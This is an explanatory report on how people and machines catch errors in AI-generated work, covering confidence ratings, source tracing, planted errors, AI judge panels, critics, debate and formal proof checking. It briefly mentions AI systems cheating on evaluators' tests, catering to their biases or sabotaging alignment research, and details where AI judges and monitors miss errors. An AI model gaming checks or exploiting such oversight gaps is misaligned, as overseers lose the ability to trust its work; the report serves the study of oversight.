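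*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of 46 questions, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. On such questions, the light could be green, or at least not red, when the answer is wrong.

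People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence ratings. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants did so when the ratings were too high or too low, and even when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. But they found out immediately after each answer whether they had been right, and doctors usually don't get such quick feedback.

### Tracing claims to their sources

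Tracing means opening the source behind each claim and judging whether it supports the claim. It should catch invented references and misreadings, which look the same on the page as correct citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how well tracing works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers.

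Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the answers without the sources, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

It does show that ratings of the sources can help identify wrong answers. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Someone who rejected every answer without such support would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) but also rejected 25 of the 168 right ones (15%).

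A source can seem to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a reviewer who finds a supporting passage has checked only that the claim matches the source, not that the source is correct, up to date or relevant to the case.

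People are more likely to trace a claim to its source when doing so is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. So a citation to "clause 14, page 17" is much more useful than one to a 40-page contract.

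### Using the product instead of reading it

Some faults appear only when someone uses the work for its intended purpose, as with the bathroom model and the X-ray setting at Brookhaven. A reviewer can test a spreadsheet by entering last year's figures and checking the result against last year's known total. She can test instructions by watching someone who has never done the job try to follow them.

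Trial use is close to what engineers call validation. But a short trial tests only the situations the reviewer thinks of, and people's checks in Wen's and Dissanayake's experiments left many faults undetected. It helps to try both a normal case and an unusual one, such as an empty file, a leap year or a customer with two addresses. A trial can also do damage if the product sends real emails or changes real records, so it needs a copy of the data. These cases show what trial use can reveal, but they don't measure how much it increases the share of errors people catch.

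### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist reminds the reviewer what to look at, and a rubric also describes what counts as good or bad. Both should help most with omissions, because an item on the list can prompt the reviewer to look for something that isn't on the page. Omissions are common in AI work. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed AI decisions about heart patients. The fault they assigned most often was leaving out an urgent action (42%), compared with 15% for settling on a diagnosis too early.

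The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths after they introduced surgical checklists. Both studies compared results from before and after hospitals adopted the checklists, so other changes may have affected the results. Hospitals may also have differed in how seriously staff took the list.

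In an older experiment that is closer to document review, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) asked graduate students to look for faults in software requirements. Students given a general checklist found no more faults than those who read however they liked, but students given a "scenario", a set of detailed questions about one kind of fault, found more. Someone checking a contract summary would probably gain little from the question "Is the summary complete?" and more from "Which clauses limit whom we can buy from?", because answering the second means reading the contract.

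A written list covers only the faults its writer foresaw. In a small 2024 study of people evaluating language models, Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed that people discover some of their criteria only by looking at outputs. A reviewer who starts with a list should therefore add to it as she works, then recheck the outputs she has already accepted.

People may apply the same written scale differently. In a pilot for the study by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors for potential harm. Their agreement on whether an error could cause at least moderate harm was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evaluators in Oliveira's study had separate criteria but kept merging them into one impression. Writing an answer for each criterion before giving an overall verdict might reduce this, though it would add a few minutes per document.

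### Planting known errors

Airport scanners can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener finds out immediately whether she caught it, and the airport gets an estimate of her catch rate. An office can do the same by changing a figure or deleting a paragraph in some of the AI's drafts before review. Someone has to keep a list of the changes and undo them afterwards, or the planted errors will reach customers.

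Planting known errors in AI output lets a reviewer estimate how many real errors she has missed, which she can't infer from her own rejections. Suppose she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, and also finds seven real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors, and about three remain. Software engineers call this method error seeding.

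The estimate is rough. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 narrows the range to 60–78%. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 35% of the real errors, the 7 found came from a total of about 20, and 13 remain.

Planting errors may also help people catch more real ones, because people demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output when errors are rare. The reviewer in the earlier calculation catches 10% of errors when 1% of outputs are bad and 32% when 5% are. If she has 1,000 outputs, ten of them bad, she normally catches one. If a colleague adds 42 outputs with planted errors, the error rate rises to 5% and she should catch about three of the ten real errors. But she also has 42 more outputs to review,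 and she wrongly rejects about seven good ones, up from fewer than one. This works only if she cares about catching the planted errors too. Otherwise, she will set her threshold by the real error rate and catch no more real errors than before.

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found some evidence that short bursts of practice help people who search images for rare targets. After practice with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept a lower threshold for reporting a target, even when targets were rare and there was no feedback. But a rare wrong clause in a report is a different kind of target, and the experiments do not show how often a document reviewer would need such practice.

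### Rejecting with a reason

Once a reviewer has found an error, she can reject the work or explain what is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared the two in November 2026, using AI systems that made a series of decisions about hospital patients as test results arrived. The researchers stopped each system at its first serious error and restarted it with different feedback. In one version, they told it only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it the problem, the right action and the medical reason. People with clinical backgrounds then rated what the systems did next for 150 errors.

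| Result | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Next decision acceptable and safe, with the error fixed | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

For every 100 errors, an explanation led to about 49 more fixes but also to about ten more cases with a new problem. The increase in new problems is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 19 percentage points. The same correction in ordinary prose fixed 72.6% of errors, so the format hardly mattered.

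The corrections themselves rarely contained a new risk. Chen and colleagues suspect the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. A model revising a report could similarly apply one comment too widely. After sending a correction, a reviewer should check the whole new version, not only the sentence she complained about.

The study measured how AI systems respond to feedback, not how well people find errors. Requiring reasons could even make people reject less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. It may be better to let reviewers reject something with one click and write the reason afterwards.

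### Checking the contract summary

The manager with the 40-page supplier contract could combine several of these practices:

1. **Write the criteria first.** Before opening the summary, she spends five minutes writing down what she has to decide and what would stop her from signing. Her list includes "we must be able to keep our present supplier as a backup".
2. **Ask for evidence without a verdict.** She gives the model the list and asks it to quote every clause that bears on each item, with its number, and not to say whether she should sign. Clause 31 should now turn up. She or her assistant also searches the contract for words such as "exclusive", "other suppliers" and "third party", in case the model misses it.
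3. **Trace in both directions.** Her assistant has already checked each sentence of the summary against the contract. He now goes through the contract and marks every clause that the summary leaves out. With 45 clauses at 20 seconds each, this takes 15 minutes, and he shows her any clause that restricts the company.
4. **Use the summary.** She imagines that the new supplier fails in the second year, and tries to work out from the page whether she could place an order with the old one. The page doesn't answer the question, so she has to look in the contract.
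5. **Reject with a reason.** She tells the model that the summary omits clause 31, that the clause matters because she wants a second supplier, and that the new version should list every restriction on whom the company can buy from. She then checks the whole new page.

A traffic-light rating from other models would probably not have helped her, because those models would have had no more information about the backup supplier than the model that wrote the original summary.

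The steps might take an hour in total, which is too long for a contract to rent a coffee machine. But suppose that signing a contract by mistake would create 100 hours of work, that one such summary in 20 obscures a reason not to sign, and that the steps catch 80% of these. The steps would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 hours per summary. Planting errors makes sense only for a department that reviews hundreds of contracts a year.

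### How strong is the evidence?

The practices below are ranked by the evidence that they help people catch errors in written work or analysis, especially work produced by AI. A practice near the bottom may still work well, but its evidence may come from other kinds of work.

| Practice | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence without the verdict | Experiments on real AI text, with an overall gain | The gain disappeared as people got better at the task |
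| 2. Warning about the case | One randomised trial with 72 doctors | A false green light may reassure people |
| 3. Deciding first | Several experiments with wrong advice | Mixed results, and people often drop their own answer |
| 4. Tracing claims to sources | A study of 46 physicians | No comparison group without sources |
| 5. Planting errors | Experiments with images | Little to show that it works for documents |
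| 6. Checklists and rubrics | Studies of surgery and software requirements | General lists may add nothing |
| 7. Using the product | Professional custom and individual cases | No measured catch rate in these cases |
| 8. Writing acceptance criteria first | Professional custom and the analogy with deciding first | The experiments on deciding first did not test it |

Structured correction is not in the table because it starts after someone has caught the error. There is good evidence that it gets more errors fixed, at least for AI systems making medical decisions.

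## Which parts of the check can be given to machines?

Most of the practices that help people catch errors take time, which is a reason to give some of the checking to another program. A proof checker can do all of the checking when someone has written down exactly what the work must satisfy. Other kinds of machine checking have helped less. AI assistance has tended to change which errors people catch without making them much more accurate overall, and panels of AI judges have done little better than their best member.

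### People and models make different mistakes

If people and AI make different mistakes, a good combination of the two would beat either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a team led by Sampura Research, looked for it in tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from 416 people hired online. Depending on the item, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which proposed answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

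The researchers kept only sets of tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. The results therefore don't show how people and AI compare on ordinary work.

People were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but often on different ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
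| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would fail only where both were wrong, and would score 78.0%. That is almost 13 points more than Sonnet scores alone, though nobody can choose that well.

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% or so (0.375 × 0.347) expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. Between Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.60. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

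Among the robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also accepted 15 safe tasks that people had refused for no good reason, while people accepted just one safe task that Sonnet had refused.

### Help that changes which errors people catch

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose one. The screen listed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people would not simply choose the answer with the highest confidence.

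In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the rest blank for the person to fill in. It then either split the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

People were less accurate with help than without it on items that the models got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with its candidate answers and 36.7% without help. On items that Gemini got wrong, it was 21.8% with the subtasks and 36.2% without help. Overall accuracy differed little, at 61.7% with the candidate answers, 64.5% with the subtasks and 62.5% without help.

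Counting the items shows how an average can hide this. Out of every 1,000, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong, and people do as follows:

| | Right where Sonnet is right | Right where Sonnet is wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gain 48 items and lose 56, so their total barely changes, but the losses matter more to an employer who already has Sonnet's answers. The extra 48 add nothing because Sonnet already had them right, and nobody else will make the 56 lost corrections. Even a perfect chooser between people's answers and Sonnet's would now get 724 items right instead of 780. With the subtasks, people's average rose by two points, while the perfect chooser's score fell from about 77% to 71%.

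For example, in one item a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and it answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the AI said it had no information. All three unaided people correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included the correct answer and the reason for it, but two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong one. Across the deception tasks, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time.

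The subtasks were supposed to give people the uncertain parts. But on the questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. For one question about a Danish film director, three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and reached a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the screen never showed it.

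Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish causation. They collected the assisted and unassisted judgments in separate recruitment rounds and have no record that people were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed. The assistants also lacked web search on questions where the models in the comparison could use it, which could explain part of the 26-point drop in accuracy when people saw candidate answers to factual questions. Still, experiments with planted wrong advice have found the same pattern.

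Another option is to leave people unaided and have a program choose between their answer and the model's. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, even the rule that did best in hindsight scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two, people or model. Such a rule depends on weak signs of who is wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, and agreement among the three people scored 0.64.

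A model's confidence is least reliable for catching the errors that matter most. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule missed 39 useful human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. If an office sent people only the items its model was unsure about, they would never see such mistakes. Another rule, fitted to Gemini, chose the AI every time and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

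### Why more AI judges add so little

A company could also ask several models to judge each piece of work and take a vote. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. This old result about juries depends on the mistakes being independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested majority voting among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

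A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so with this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes. By the same formula, two models with Shi's correlation of 0.60 are worth 1.25 votes, and a person and a model with a correlation of 0.41 are worth 1.42.

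The overlap also makes agreement among the judges weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers, or one in eleven, were wrong. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall, although some items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best judge because weaker judges that made similar mistakes outvoted it.

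Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 judges and still found only about two effective votes on right-or-wrong errors. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) found much the same with planted errors. Six models examined records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Each of the 416 faulty records was a copy of a correct one with a single error added, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory test. Each judge's score was its catch rate minus its false-rejection rate, so a judge that flagged everything would score 0. The best single judge scored 0.81, and the six together scored about 0.85.

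The judges' scores depended far more on what they could see than on how many judges there were. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and scored about 0. Judges who saw the full record, including what the hospital system had returned, scored 0.75 on average. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered detection of misreported test results by 18 points. In nine of the 40 verdicts Ghafouri reviewed, the judge called the record safe even though its explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the record.

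Combining the judges with a conventional program worked much better than adding more judges. The program tested each record against fixed rules, such as whether a laboratory result came before the order that depended on it.

| Planted error | Rule-based program | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
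| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

Rejecting a record when either the rule-based program or the majority flagged it caught 97% of the errors. This figure makes the combination look somewhat better than it is, because a record counted as correct only if it had already passed the program, so the study could not show how often the program rejects good work.

If only 1% of records were faulty, three out of four of the strongest judge's warnings would be false alarms, according to Ghafouri's estimate.

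A model that writes well may still judge writing poorly. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists working in 30 languages wrote sentences that test difficult points of grammar. Models that translated competently were often near chance at telling which sentences were correct. Most of their errors were accepting faulty sentences, which a checker is supposed to catch. But the linguists had selected the items that models did worst on, so models should do better at ordinary proofreading.

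### Critics and debate

An AI critic points out possible faults, and a person makes the final judgment. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, using programs that people had deliberately added bugs to. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and raters preferred its criticisms to theirs 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that did not exist.

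People who worked with the critic did better than people alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself but reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person mainly lowered the false-rejection rate. Shi and colleagues count this among the mixed results of AI-assisted oversight because the team was no better than the model alone at finding faults. The AI reviewers studied by Kirgis and colleagues had a related weakness, burying fatal objections among minor ones.

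In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and criticize each other's arguments before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that honesty would be the better strategy.

The first experiments had conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or any arguments. The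 models could quote from the story, and a program showed the judges which quotations were genuine.

In these successes, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Shi and colleagues summed up the research in 2026 and concluded that debate helps mainly in such cases. That may be why two opposing arguments made so little difference in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Another possible reason is that the arguments were fixed, so the two sides could not answer each other.

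The supplier contract looks like a good case for debate, because the manager has not read its 40 pages. A model rewarded for arguing against signing would have reason to raise whatever the other side had left out, including clause 31. The manager would see at once why the clause mattered, even though neither model knew about her backup supplier. But none of these experiments tested whether debate reveals omissions.

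### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Judges, critics and debaters can be wrong, so a person still has to decide whether to believe them. Formal proof checking avoids this problem for statements precise enough to prove. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step.

A machine can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. "Even" means "twice some whole number", so the two numbers are 2m and 2n, and the proof has to supply a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. The checker works through the algebra and accepts the proof if k is m + n but rejects it if k is m + n + 1, whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model that guessed.

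Proof checking suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The part people have to trust is a small program that experts can examine, and it stays the same no matter how many proofs it checks.

Machine checking also makes low success rates tolerable. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent using Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Systems have since done far more. An agent that succeeds on one problem in 40 would be a nuisance if mathematicians had to read every attempt to find out which ones worked.

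Computers can check proofs that are too long for a person to reasonably read. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. That proof has 13 million lines and would take 150 days to read at one line a second without stopping.

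Running the check is not always easy. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory on Claude's proof. He declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also have faults. In 2026, Lean had a "soundness bug", an error that could let it accept an invalid proof. But one fault in a small, much-studied program is easier to find and repair than faults scattered through millions of lines.

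The same approach works for software, where a proof can cover every possible input at once. Developers often look for crashes by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs, but they can never try them all this way. There are about 10²⁴ different ten-byte inputs, and testing a billion a second would take 38 million years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this kind of work used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the team automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then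 proved that the programs could not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

### Proved and useless

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement says what they meant.

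The proofs for the 123 libraries show little about whether the libraries do their job. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs in a simplified model of a computer. They show that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That rules out many of the faults that attackers exploit. But a library meant to open photographs would also pass if it always returned a blank picture, unless the test checked the picture.

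A very small program shows how this works. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. In Lean, a program and a proof that it meets this specification could look like this:

```
def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
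```

The first line defines a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The theorem says that, for every possible input, each number in the output is no larger than the ones after it. An empty list contains no numbers that could be out of order, so the theorem is true and the proof takes a single step. The program is useless all the same. Tightening the specification excludes this program but lets in others:

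| Specification | A program that satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Returns an empty list | (nothing) |
| In order and as long as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, using only numbers from it | Repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| In order, with each number as often as in the input | Must sort correctly | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification is right for numbers but may still be wrong for the job. An office might use a program with the same guarantee to sort invoices by date. If the dates are stored as text, the program will put "10 March" before "2 January" because the character 1 comes before 2. The invoices will then be in the wrong order even though the proof holds. Similarly, a developer could prove that the train doors in the earlier example always open when the speed is zero, but the doors would still open in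 the tunnel.

A specification that requires too much is less dangerous than one that requires too little, because the proof fails. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it will compile, and someone who tried to prove it would soon find out that something was wrong. A statement that requires too little is usually easier to prove than the intended one, and its proof compiles without errors.

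Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 of 290 theorems whose Lean code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper gives a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main result in these cases, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume that it does.

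In December, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere cannot differ from it in its finer, "smooth" structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which that proof does not cover.

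Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense for a complete catalogue, since a mistake in one entry would probably make the theorem false. A proof would not be good evidence of a correct specification for the sorting program, because the weakest specification is the easiest to satisfy.

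Machines can help test a specification, provided that a person judges the results. Someone could ask a model for a program that satisfies the specification while doing as little as possible. If the checker accepts a program that returns an empty list, the specification is missing a requirement. The FrontierCode maintainers did something similar when they tried to get deliberately wrong solutions past their own grading. Anyone can see that an empty list is useless, but noticing that the invoices are in the wrong order requires knowing what the office needs them for. A proof that the contract summary was complete would need a definition of "complete" that covered the backup supplier, and only the manager could have provided that definition.

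## Can people judge work that they could not have produced?

A person who could never have solved a hard Sudoku can still confirm in a minute or two that someone else's solution is right. Some researchers expect that people will likewise be able to check much of what AI produces, even after they can no longer do the work themselves. This is reasonable for work that comes with a quick test of whether it succeeded, but most contract summaries, research proposals and safety assessments have no such test, and experts who judge research proposals by reading them often disagree with one another.

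### Why checking can be easier than producing

Someone solving a Sudoku may try hundreds of possibilities, but a checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are still in place. The difference is even clearer in factorisation. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Computer scientists call the pair of factors a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets people confirm an answer they could not have found.

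Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist in the field, had argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, replied that this was probably wrong, because experience in research and development shows that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in nearly every domain. He gave little argument for this view and said it was not central to his own plans.

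In the same post, he conceded a limit to the argument. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. Engineers can check a bridge design partly because earlier bridges fell down and other engineers worked out why. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force anyone to solve it until it is too late.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives examples of work that is easier to check than to produce and of work that is not. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can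 make checking easier. Wei also writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. This seems too hopeful, because a layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages.

Under Wei's "verifier's law," the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easiest to verify when people agree on what a good solution is and have a check that takes seconds, works on many solutions at once, correlates closely with quality and can rank solutions. If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at the work that is easiest to check, and human judgment will matter most for the remaining work, where both the AI's output and the check are less reliable.

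### Work without a quick test

A claim that something exists is often easy to check, because the person making it can point to the thing, but a claim that something doesn't exist usually has no short proof. Suppose a manager asks a model whether her supplier contract rules out a second supplier. If the answer is that clause 31 does, she can read clause 31, but if the answer is that no clause does, someone has to read all 45 to be sure. Anyone who relies on a summary is trusting that nothing important is missing, which is a claim of this second kind.

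AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and used leading language models and two commercial review tools to review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which would probably increase as more systems were used.

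A research paper also leaves out most of the work behind it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment on papers by automated research systems, some of which had hidden flaws in their methods. Audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, on a balanced set where guessing would score about 50%. With records of how the system did the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The limits of manuscript-only audits probably apply to both human and AI auditors, because neither can tell from a manuscript which experiments its author ran but didn't mention.

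Sometimes the evidence that would settle whether work is good doesn't exist yet. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random. Each project took 103 hours on average. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

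| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, expected from the proposal | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after the experiments | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall, from the proposal | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after the experiments | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead once people tried them. Human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. It is statistically clear, however, that the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores. Harsher reviewing doesn't easily explain this, because the human ideas kept almost the same score for effectiveness. An idea's scores before and after it was tried were mostly only weakly related, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem less exciting afterwards. The model is now old, and newer ones may have better ideas, but the result also shows that experts can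 tell little about an idea before anyone has tried it.

### Handing over AI safety research

Some AI safety researchers want to give AI agents a growing share of alignment research, because AI may otherwise improve faster than people can study it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could tell if the agents' work was good. Even a model that isn't trying to sabotage the research might cater to its evaluators' biases, cheat on their tests or produce work they don't know how to judge.

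Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Making a model less sycophantic on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a training method removes cheating or only hides it |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging a safety plan for systems nobody has built |

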